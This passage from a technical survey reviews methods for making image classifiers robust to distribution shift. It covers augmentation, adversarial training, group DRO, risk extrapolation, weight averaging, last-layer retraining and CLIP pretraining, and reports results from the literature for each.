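Here $p_{\mathrm{orig}}$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the predicted class probabilities for the original and the two altered images. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, measures how far the three predictions are from their average, and it is zero when all three are identical.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on changes that were not in its list. They used the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C and a version of CIFAR-10 with the same corruptions, and removed every overlapping operation from training, so the network never trained on added noise, blur or changes in brightness. On corrupted CIFAR-10, its error was 11.2%, against 26.9% with standard training. Random chains of operations alone lowered the error to 17.0%, adding mixing lowered it to 13.1%, and the consistency term accounted for the rest of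 the reduction.

The ImageNet-C score, which measures error relative to that of an older network, fell from 80.6% to 68.4%. Error on clean ImageNet also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%. These results show that variety in training can help with changes that were not among the training operations. However, the corruptions and the training operations are both computer-made changes to familiar pictures, so the results are weaker evidence that variety helps with new places or new kinds of object.

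Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, vary the style of an image inside the network. Each channel in a convolutional network records where a certain feature appears in the image. In the early layers, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a channel largely reflect style, such as colour and texture. MixStyle takes the features $x$ of one image and $x'$ of another, and gives the first image a blend of the two styles:

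$$\big[m\,\sigma(x)+(1-m)\,\sigma(x')\big]\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + m\,\mu(x)+(1-m)\,\mu(x')$$

The weight $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the label remains that of the first image. On PACS, this raised average accuracy on the held-out style from 79.5% to 83.7%. Accuracy rose from 77.0% to 84.1% on art paintings and from 69.2% to 75.9% on sketches, but hardly changed on photographs.

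More variety is not always better. On the same test, CutMix, which replaces part of one picture with part of another, lowered average accuracy to 76.8%. Accuracy fell to 75.6% when Zhou and colleagues also applied MixStyle to the last block of the network. The statistics in that block carry information about the class, so mixing them can make the label wrong. Every augmentation relies on an assumption about which changes leave the label correct, and Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a colour change can make one species of bird look like another.

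### Adversarial training

Random changes rarely reveal a model's worst weaknesses. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reports that random noise usually has to be very strong to fool a neural network, but a tiny, carefully computed change can do so for almost any image.

A linear model helps explain the difference. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, and all the weights have the same size $c$. If every pixel value moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by about $\sqrt{3072}\,\varepsilon c \approx 55\,\varepsilon c$. If an attacker chooses each direction to lower the score, it falls by $3072\,\varepsilon c$, about 55 times as far. For a neural network, the gradient of the loss gives an attacker similar information about small changes.

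Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $L$ its loss, and $\mathcal{S}$ the changes the threat model allows. The inner problem is to attack the current model, and the outer problem is to train a model that withstands the attack.

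The usual method for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). When no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, training works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Its sign shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
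4. If a pixel value is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Update the model to lower its loss on the altered image, with the correct label.

Steps 2 to 4 correspond to the formula

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection in step 4. With a limit of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel value that always moves the same way reaches the limit in at most eight steps, wherever it started, and the projection then cancels any further movement. The attack has to run again at every update, because a change that fools the current model may not fool the next one.

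If the inner search always found the worst allowed change, a low training loss would guarantee that no allowed attack could succeed on the training examples. But PGD might miss a much more harmful change. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjecture that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. The similar losses are good evidence that the search works, but not proof.

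Their best networks correctly classified 89% of MNIST digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 pictures under the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that a network needs much more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. In Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the average error on these images across four kinds of network rose from 5.4% with standard training to 17.3% with adversarial training.

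### Group distributionally robust optimisation

When the developer knows which groups of examples are likely to cause trouble, the uncertainty set can be much more specific. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every possible mixture of the known groups. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The problem then becomes

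$$\min_f \ \max_{g} \ R_g(f)$$

where $R_g$ is the risk in group $g$. Their algorithm, group DRO, keeps a weight for each group. During training, it raises the weights of groups with high losses, rescales all the weights to add up to one, and multiplies each example's gradient by the weight of its group. This adds less than 5% to the training time.

To test it, Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water or land. In training, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Each combination of bird and background forms a group, and the smallest of the four, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so a model that relies on the background does badly on the two unusual combinations.

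Group DRO has a problem with large networks, which can fit every training image perfectly. If the loss is zero on every example, the average loss and the worst-group loss are both zero, so group DRO has nothing left to improve. The network may have memorised the 56 waterbirds on land, which does not help it recognise new ones.

Strong regularisation prevents the model from fitting the training data perfectly, so it must make some errors. Ordinary training tends to concentrate these errors in small groups, which contribute little to the average loss. Group DRO prevents this. Sagawa and colleagues tried an $\ell_2$ penalty, which keeps the parameters small, at 10,000 times its default strength for Waterbirds. They also tried early stopping, which here meant a single pass through the training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data for Waterbirds and for CelebA, a set of celebrity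 photographs in which the model predicts hair colour and the smallest group is blond men.

| Dataset and training | Usual settings | Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 60.0% | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 76.9% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, ordinary training | 41.1% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 41.1% | 86.7% | 88.3% |

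The explanation fits the CelebA results well, since group DRO made no difference on that dataset until regularisation was strong. But it is incomplete, because on Waterbirds group DRO was already 17 points ahead with the usual settings, even though both models fitted the training data perfectly.

Sagawa and colleagues also adjust for group size, because a model is more likely to overfit a small group. They add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples. With $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the group of 56 images but would add only 0.03 for a group of 3,600. After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

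Sampling each group equally often is simpler and can achieve much of this gain, reaching 88.0% on Waterbirds. But on MultiNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, equal sampling reached only 64.8% in the worst group, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO. Equal sampling appears to have overemphasised a rare group at the expense of others. Group DRO can avoid this because it adjusts each group's weight according to its loss during training.

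Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, though the labels don't have to be exact. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was still 78.9%. More seriously, group DRO prepares a model only for mixtures of the groups in its training data. On Colored MNIST, for example, optimising for the worse of the two training domains does little to stop the model from relying on colour.

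### Risk extrapolation

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) try to prepare a model for larger shifts than any in its training data. They assume that future conditions will vary in the same ways as the training domains, but perhaps by more.

Training on the worst domain is equivalent to choosing weights $\lambda_d$ for the domains, none of them negative, that add up to one and make the weighted risk as high as possible. Krueger and colleagues allow negative weights, down to a limit $\lambda_{\min}$. Their minimax objective, MM-REx, is

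$$\min_f \ \max_{\substack{\sum_d \lambda_d = 1 \\ \lambda_d \ge \lambda_{\min}}} \ \sum_d \lambda_d R_d(f)$$

Suppose a model has a risk of 0.2 in one domain and 0.4 in another. Without negative weights, the maximum puts all the weight on the second domain and equals 0.4. If $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, the maximum uses weights of −1 and 2, and equals $-0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6$. The value 0.6 is an extrapolation, because the risk rises by 0.2 from the first domain to the second and would rise by another 0.2 if conditions changed by the same amount again.

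For comparison, two other models each have the same risk in both domains, so their weighted risk equals that risk for any weights that add up to one.

| Risks in the two domains | Average | Worst domain | Weights of −1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The model with a risk of 0.33 in both domains has a higher average risk than the one with 0.2 and 0.4, but MM-REx and worst-domain training would both rank it higher. The two methods differ on the last model, which has a risk of 0.45. Worst-domain training would reject it in favour of the first model, whose highest risk is only 0.4. MM-REx would choose the last model because 0.45 is less than the first model's objective value of 0.60.

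Colored MNIST shows why it can make sense to accept a higher risk in every training domain. Its training domains have swap probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, and weighting these by −7 and 8 gives the test domain's swap probability: $-7 \times 0.1 + 8 \times 0.2 = 0.9$. A model that uses only colour has training error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, so the same weights give its test error of 0.9. Extrapolation can also go too far, since weights of 3 and −2 would give a swap probability of −0.1, which is impossible.

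With two domains, the MM-REx objective simplifies to the average risk plus a penalty on the difference:

$$\frac{R_1+R_2}{2} + \left(\tfrac12 - \lambda_{\min}\right)|R_1-R_2|$$

In the example, this is $0.3 + 1.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. As $\lambda_{\min}$ becomes more negative, the penalty grows and pushes the two risks towards equality. Krueger and colleagues found it simpler and more stable to penalise the variance of the risks instead. This version is called V-REx:

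$$\min_f \ \sum_d R_d(f) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big)$$

The risks 0.2 and 0.4 have a sum of 0.6 and a variance of 0.01. The model with 0.33 in both domains has a sum of 0.66 and no variance, so its V-REx objective is lower than that of the model with unequal risks when $\beta$ is above 6. For the model with 0.45 in both domains to have the lower objective, $\beta$ must be above 30.

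On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the reversed domain, against 66.9% for invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and 22.3% for worst-domain training. The settings came from earlier tuning on the test domain, so these figures show how well the penalty can work when the right settings are already known. When Krueger and colleagues chose the settings using the training domains instead, V-REx averaged 52.1% across the three domains, against 52.0% for ordinary training.

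V-REx has an advantage over IRM when the mix of inputs also changes. It was clearly more accurate in versions of Colored MNIST where the training domains also contained different proportions of digits or shades. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2022) later used the same penalty with each type of attack as a domain.

Equal risks are a poor goal when some domains are noisier than others. In the regression example from the previous section, the causal rule has error variances of 10 and 20, compared with about 0.92 and 0.96 for the pooled model. The pooled model's risks are lower and closer to equal, so V-REx favours the wrong model at every value of $\beta$. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their method treats a domain that the model has not yet learned the same way as one that is unavoidably noisy, and it may make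 predictions equally bad everywhere as a result.

### Quantile risk minimisation

A developer may want more protection than an average gives without preparing for every possible domain. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, treat the training and test domains as random draws from one population. They look for a model whose risk stays low with probability $\alpha$ when a new domain arrives:

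$$\min_{f,\,t} \ t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{d}\{R_d(f) \le t\} \ge \alpha$$

The smallest such $t$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the model's risks. Suppose a population has ten equally likely hospitals, and the model's risk is between 0.1 and 0.2 at nine of them and 0.6 at the tenth. Worst-case training would minimise the risk at the tenth hospital. With $\alpha = 0.9$, training would instead minimise the highest risk among the other nine. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the median risk, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the worst case.

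In practice, the developer has only a few training domains and must estimate the distribution of risks from them. Eastwood and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the training risks, with a tail that extends beyond the highest one. If the curve is a normal distribution, its quantile is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple grows with $\alpha$. For risks of 0.2 and 0.4, the mean is 0.3 and the sample standard deviation is 0.14, so the estimated quantile is 0.30 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.48 at $\alpha=0.9$. At $\alpha=0.9$, a model with a risk of 0.45 in both domains would be the better choice, as in MM-REx. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the method also pushes all the risks towards equality.

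This explains its success on Colored MNIST, where it reached 71.4% in the reversed domain, compared with 71.6% for V-REx and 29.0% for group DRO. These results depended on starting with a period of ordinary training. From a random start, the quantile method reached only 53.4% and V-REx 55.2%.

### The objection of over-caution

A model trained for unlikely conditions may do worse in likely ones. Sagawa and colleagues themselves warn that a very broad uncertainty set can produce "overly pessimistic models". In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of DRO that covers all distributions within some distance of the training data.

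When training minimises only the worst risk across domains, one bad domain can keep improvements in the others from affecting the objective. For example, a wildlife camera might have a lens so fogged that no model can achieve a risk below 0.5 on its pictures. Lowering the risk at every other camera from 0.4 to 0.1 would then leave the objective unchanged.

Eastwood and colleagues' results on iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset in WILDS, suggest that this can matter in practice. They trained on pictures from 243 cameras and measured the risk at 48 others.

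| Training method | Average risk | 90th-percentile risk | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile method, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile method, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Group DRO did worse than ordinary training on average and even at the worst test camera. The quantile method did better than ordinary training on all three measures. Its lower average loss is surprising, because ordinary training minimises average loss. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test cameras may not be representative.

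Supporters of worst-case training reply that the fault lies in the choice of which set of shifts to prepare for. Sagawa and colleagues use prior knowledge of spurious features to define a few groups, and allow only shifts in the mix of those groups. These shifts can still be large, such as a test with only waterbirds on land. Krueger and colleagues use the differences between training domains to choose the shifts. Both approaches require that someone has already collected suitable groups or domains.

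Eastwood and colleagues would rather change how developers collect data. They propose choosing 100 American hospitals at random, training a model on their data with the desired $\alpha$, and using it in all American hospitals, where it should succeed with a probability of about $\alpha$. They admit that real domains are rarely independent draws, since hospitals share funders and suppliers, and that new hospitals could make the estimate inaccurate. But they consider the assumption of independence easier to defend than the assumption that only one type of shift will occur, because developers can come closer to meeting it by sampling more carefully.

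## The case for ordinary training done well

Invariance penalties and worst-case objectives both replace the ordinary training loss. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ordinary training (ERM) can do as well without them. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues go further, arguing in *ERM++* (2023) that even that baseline neglected important parts of the training recipe. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) that an ordinary network usually learns the features it needs, even when its predictions rely on spurious ones.

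### The ERM++ recipe

Researchers rarely train these models from scratch. They take a network that has already learned from a large collection of images and fine-tune it on the training domains. Teterwak and colleagues point out that the pretraining data may resemble the new domain more closely than the training domains do. For example, a network might learn from photographs in pretraining and from sketches in fine-tuning, and then meet photographs again in the test. If it forgets what it learned about photographs, its accuracy falls. Their recipe tries to prevent this, and also to make fuller use of the training data:

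1. Start from strong pretrained weights. For a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, these come from ImageNet training with AugMix. For a ViT-B, a vision transformer, they come from DINOv2.
2. Add a new last layer for the task and train only that layer for the first 500 steps. Its random starting weights would otherwise cause large updates that damage the pretrained features.
3. Fine-tune the rest of the network. In a ResNet, let the statistics that normalise each batch vary, which adds some helpful noise. In a transformer, train only the attention layers.
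4. When accuracy on a held-back fifth of the training data stops improving, divide the learning rate by ten and continue. Do this twice, and stop at the third plateau.
5. Train again with the same length and learning rates on all the data, including the held-back fifth.
6. For predictions, use the average of the parameters over the training run instead of their final values.

With a ResNet-50, ERM++ averaged 68.9% accuracy on five datasets: PACS, OfficeHome, DomainNet, the camera-trap pictures and VLCS, which combines photographs from four sources. This is 5.6 points above Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's baseline and 4.7 points above a later rerun of it. With a ViT-B/16, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 78.6%.

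To find out which parts mattered for the ResNet-50, Teterwak and colleagues added them one at a time to an earlier baseline, in the order shown below. They also removed each part separately from the finished recipe. The table gives the change in average accuracy in percentage points.

| Part | Added in turn | Removed from the full recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter averaging | +2.3 | −3.0 |
| Retraining on all the data | +0.5 | −1.2 |
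| Training the last layer first | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Automatic training length | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Stronger starting weights | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| Varying batch statistics | already in the baseline | −0.6 |

Parameter averaging contributed most by either measure. Retraining on all the data helped mainly on DomainNet, where accuracy was five points lower without it. Teterwak and colleagues consider the retraining fair because other methods also use the held-back data, to choose their settings.

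The starting weights with the highest ImageNet accuracy did not generalise best. One set of ResNet-50 weights scored 80.4% on ImageNet but led to only 62.3% on the new domains, whereas the AugMix weights scored 79.0% and led to 68.4%. The choice mattered even more for the transformer, with ERM++ averaging 65.3% from ImageNet weights, 76.9% from CLIP and 78.6% from DINOv2, so a careful training recipe can't make up for weak pretraining.

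Special losses also help less when the training recipe is better. MIRO, which keeps the features close to the pretrained ones, raised the older baseline from 64.2% to 65.9% but raised ERM++ only from 68.9% to 69.4%.

### Averaging parameters

Averaging the parameters of a neural network is an odd thing to do, because the network's output is not a linear function of them. It works when the parameters are close together. If $\bar\theta$ is the average of $M$ sets of parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$, then for each of them

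$$f(x,\theta_m) \approx f(x,\bar\theta) + (\theta_m-\bar\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x,\bar\theta)$$

The differences $\theta_m-\bar\theta$ add up to zero, so averaging the predictions cancels the last terms. The averaged network therefore predicts almost the same as an ensemble, which runs all $M$ networks and averages their outputs, but it needs only as much compute as a single network. The difference between the two predictions grows with the square of the distance between the networks' parameters.

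In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) average the parameters from every step in one stretch of a training run, chosen using the validation loss. The stretch begins at the first point where the loss is no higher than at the next few measurements (they compare three in a row). It ends once six measurements in a row exceed the starting loss multiplied by a set factor, usually 1.3. If the starting loss is 0.20, for example, averaging stops when the loss stays above 0.26 for six measurements. This leaves out the early steps, when the network is still learning the task, and the late ones, when it overfits.

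SWAD raised average accuracy on the five datasets from 63.3% to 66.9%. Cha and colleagues tested its parts on PACS and VLCS, where the full method's average accuracy was 83.0%. This fell to 82.2% when they averaged the weights from only every hundredth step, and to 81.7% when they averaged the weights over a fixed stretch of training.

Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, found that a simpler rule works almost as well. They start averaging soon after fine-tuning begins, at step $t_0$, and continue to the end:

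$$\hat\theta_t = \frac{1}{t-t_0+1}\sum_{s=t_0}^{t}\theta_s$$

Training continues from the latest parameters $\theta_t$, and the average $\hat\theta_t$ is used only for validation and prediction. This simple moving average reached 66.5%, close to SWAD's result, without SWAD's three extra settings.

Averaging also makes it easier to decide when to stop training. Without it, accuracy on a new domain can swing widely during training while validation accuracy hardly moves. Arpit and colleagues measured the rank correlation between validation accuracy and accuracy at a new camera location across the checkpoints of a run (1 is a perfect ranking). At four locations, the correlation was 0.03 to 0.30 for ordinary checkpoints and 0.52 to 0.90 for averaged ones. Validation accuracy was still a poor guide for choosing between separately trained models, which is a reason to combine them instead of picking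 one.

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) present a method called DiWA in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They fine-tune many copies of one pretrained network in separate runs, varying settings such as learning rate, dropout and data order, and then average the parameters of all the runs. In another version, they add runs to the average one at a time, from highest to lowest validation accuracy, and keep a run only if the averaged network does not get worse on the validation data.

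The runs must share the same starting weights, including those of the last layer, and their settings must not differ too much. Otherwise their final weights may be too far apart, and the averaged network can be less accurate than the individual networks.

In Ramé and colleagues' best setup, ordinary training scored 65.6%, a moving average within one run 67.1%, DiWA with 20 runs 67.6%, and DiWA with 60 runs 68.0%. The moving average therefore achieved most of the gain with a single run.

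### Flat minima or lower variance

Cha and colleagues explain the gain by the shape of the loss around the solution. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. A new domain changes the loss function, so a solution at the edge of a low region may end up outside it, and one in the middle of a wide low region is safer. They found that ordinary training tends to stop near the edge and that averaging moves the solution towards the centre. They also prove a bound on the risk in a new domain $T$:

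$$R_T(\theta) < \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}\hat R(\theta+\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Div} + \text{a sampling term}$$

The first term is the highest training loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the parameters, which is low for a flat minimum. $\mathrm{Div}$ is the average difference between the training domains and the new one. Ramé and colleagues object that these two terms do not interact. A flatter minimum lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is large or absent, so the bound does not explain why averaging should help with shifts in particular.

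Their own explanation is that averaging cancels out the accidents of individual training runs. For squared error, the expected error of an average of $M$ models on new data is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\right] + O(\bar\Delta^2)$$

Bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible runs. Variance measures how much single runs differ from that average, covariance measures how far two runs err in the same direction, and $\bar\Delta$ reflects the distance between their parameters. Suppose the squared bias is 0.10 and the variance is 0.20, so a single model has an expected error of 0.30. If we ignore $\bar\Delta$, averaging 20 models lowers the error to about 0.25 when their covariance is 0.15, and to about 0.16 when it is 0.05. DiWA therefore uses separate runs, because their errors are more varied than those of checkpoints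 from one run.

Ramé and colleagues also show, under simplifying assumptions, that variance grows as test inputs move away from the training inputs, because the training data constrain the predictions less there. Averaging should therefore help with diversity shift, such as a new style. Correlation shift increases the bias, which averaging leaves unchanged.

The two explanations imply different results for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for flat minima directly. On OfficeHome, Ramé and colleagues found that SAM's solutions were about as flat as those of a moving average, and that combining the two methods gave even flatter ones. Yet the moving average alone was the most accurate on the held-out style. Cha and colleagues found the same pattern on the five datasets, where accuracy was 64.5% with SAM, 66.9% with SWAD and 65.5% with both. They suspect that SAM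 makes the averaged parameters less diverse, which is close to the variance argument.

Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses in the test domain, also supports the variance argument. Even when Ramé and colleagues chose the settings on the test domain, DiWA with all its runs reached 10.6% accuracy there, against 21.5% for their ordinary training and 58.5% for invariant risk minimisation. The flatness bound does not cover this case, because it assumes that the same rule determines the labels in every domain.

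Flatness may still play some part, since SAM beat ordinary training on average (64.5% against 63.3%). It is also hard to measure, because in many networks doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next alters the usual measures of flatness but leaves every prediction unchanged. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) notes that bounds based on flatness can still be sensitive to such rescaling. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) describes a measure called relative flatness that avoids the problem, and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation. But that is evidence about generalisation in general, and for shifts to new domains the SAM results favour the variance argument.

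### Retraining the last layer

Averaging does not stop a network from relying on a spurious feature. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a much smaller change often does. The last layer of a classifier adds up the features from the earlier layers, each with its own weight. If these include good features for both the bird and the background, new weights may be all the network needs. The method has four steps:

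1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Freeze it and discard the last layer.
3. Take a small separate set of examples with known groups, and drop examples at random from the larger groups until all groups are the same size.
4. Fit a new last layer to this balanced set by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

They repeat the last two steps ten times with different random subsets and average the resulting weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy. CivilComments, the one new dataset here, consists of online comments grouped by mentions of religion, race and similar attributes, and a model must label each comment as toxic or not.

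| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Retraining the last layer roughly matched group DRO while using group labels only for the validation data. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Retraining lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points compared with ordinary training. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) calls the approach the state of the art for group robustness.

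These results suggest that the ordinary network had already learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this more directly by training a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on pictures with backgrounds, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%.

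This does not always happen. In another test, each image had a simple handwritten digit in the top half and a second picture, which determined the label, in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training example, a retrained last layer could still make good use of the second picture if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of training examples, retraining worked for all three kinds of picture.

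Refitting only the last layer also has a limited effect on ImageNet networks' preference for texture over shape. When the two conflicted, an ordinary ResNet-50 went by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

A more practical limit is that someone must know which groups to balance. Other researchers had reported gains even when the separate set was as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* by varying the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, in both the training data and the separate set. Retraining clearly improved on ordinary training only when the separate set was better balanced than the training data. When the two sets were equally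 balanced, retraining gave no significant gain over ordinary training on all the data.

They conclude that methods without group labels succeed by balancing the groups indirectly. One of these, automatic feature reweighting, gives each example a weight proportional to $\exp(-\gamma\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the probability that the first network assigned to the correct class. With $\gamma=4$, an example with $\hat p=0.1$ gets thirty times the weight of one with $\hat p=0.95$. The network's mistakes are often in minority groups, so these groups get more weight without anyone labelling them. Hill and colleagues expect retraining on a set with known, balanced groups to remain the upper limit on how well such methods perform.

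Kirichenko and colleagues reply that almost every method for spurious features already needs group labels to tune its settings, so developers might as well train on the labels too. Group labels help only if the developer already suspects the right feature. For a new domain, refitting the last layer may require data from that domain. When Ramé and colleagues refitted it on a fifth of the art pictures in OfficeHome, accuracy on art rose from 62.9% to 68.0%, but domain generalisation doesn't allow training on data from the test domain.

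## The case for broad pretraining and light fine-tuning

In the ERM++ experiments, CLIP weights were a far better starting point than ImageNet weights. Some researchers conclude that broad generalisation comes mostly from varied pretraining data, and that fine-tuning on a few domains should change the pretrained features as little as possible.

### Learning from captions

CLIP is the standard example of broad pretraining. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They searched for 500,000 words and phrases and took at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each, which kept common subjects from crowding out rare ones.

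CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector of length 1. Let $u_i$ be the vector of image $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, and $t_i$ the vector of its caption. Training minimises the contrastive loss

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot t_i/\tau}}\right]$$

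where $\tau$ is a learned scale. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ from all those in the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for its caption. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so each choice had 32,768 options.

The trained model can classify pictures without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The text encoder turns "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on into vectors, and the model predicts the class whose vector is closest to the picture's. The largest CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

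### CLIP's robustness in 2021

Radford and colleagues then tested CLIP on seven natural distribution shifts from ImageNet. Models trained on ImageNet lose much of their accuracy on these shifts, and one ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes as on the standard test. Zero-shot CLIP models had much higher effective robustness and narrowed the gap between standard and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. A plausible reason is that a model never trained on ImageNet cannot learn patterns that hold only there, though it can still use spurious features that its web images share with the test images.

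When Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features on the ImageNet training set, most of the extra effective robustness disappeared. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) lists the largest model's scores on ImageNet and five of its variants. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and against random backgrounds, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

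| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | Linear classifier on CLIP features |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| ObjectNet | 70.0% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.2% | 75.3% |

The classifier's accuracy rose nine points on ImageNet and almost six on ImageNetV2, whose makers copied ImageNet's collection process, but fell on the other four datasets. Part of zero-shot CLIP's effective robustness comes from its lower score on ImageNet, which is not the distribution CLIP was trained on.

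Accuracy on the shifted data itself also improved, so that is not the whole explanation. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that zero-shot CLIP beat the corresponding ImageNet models on every natural shift tested except ImageNetV2. On the benchmark's other kinds of shift, CLIP generally did no better than the ImageNet models. Zero-shot CLIP was also weak on specialised tasks, such as classifying satellite images and detecting tumours in lymph nodes.

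### Data, language or loss

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang and colleagues separated five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had largely ruled out the number of images, because training on a random subset of the same data lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged.

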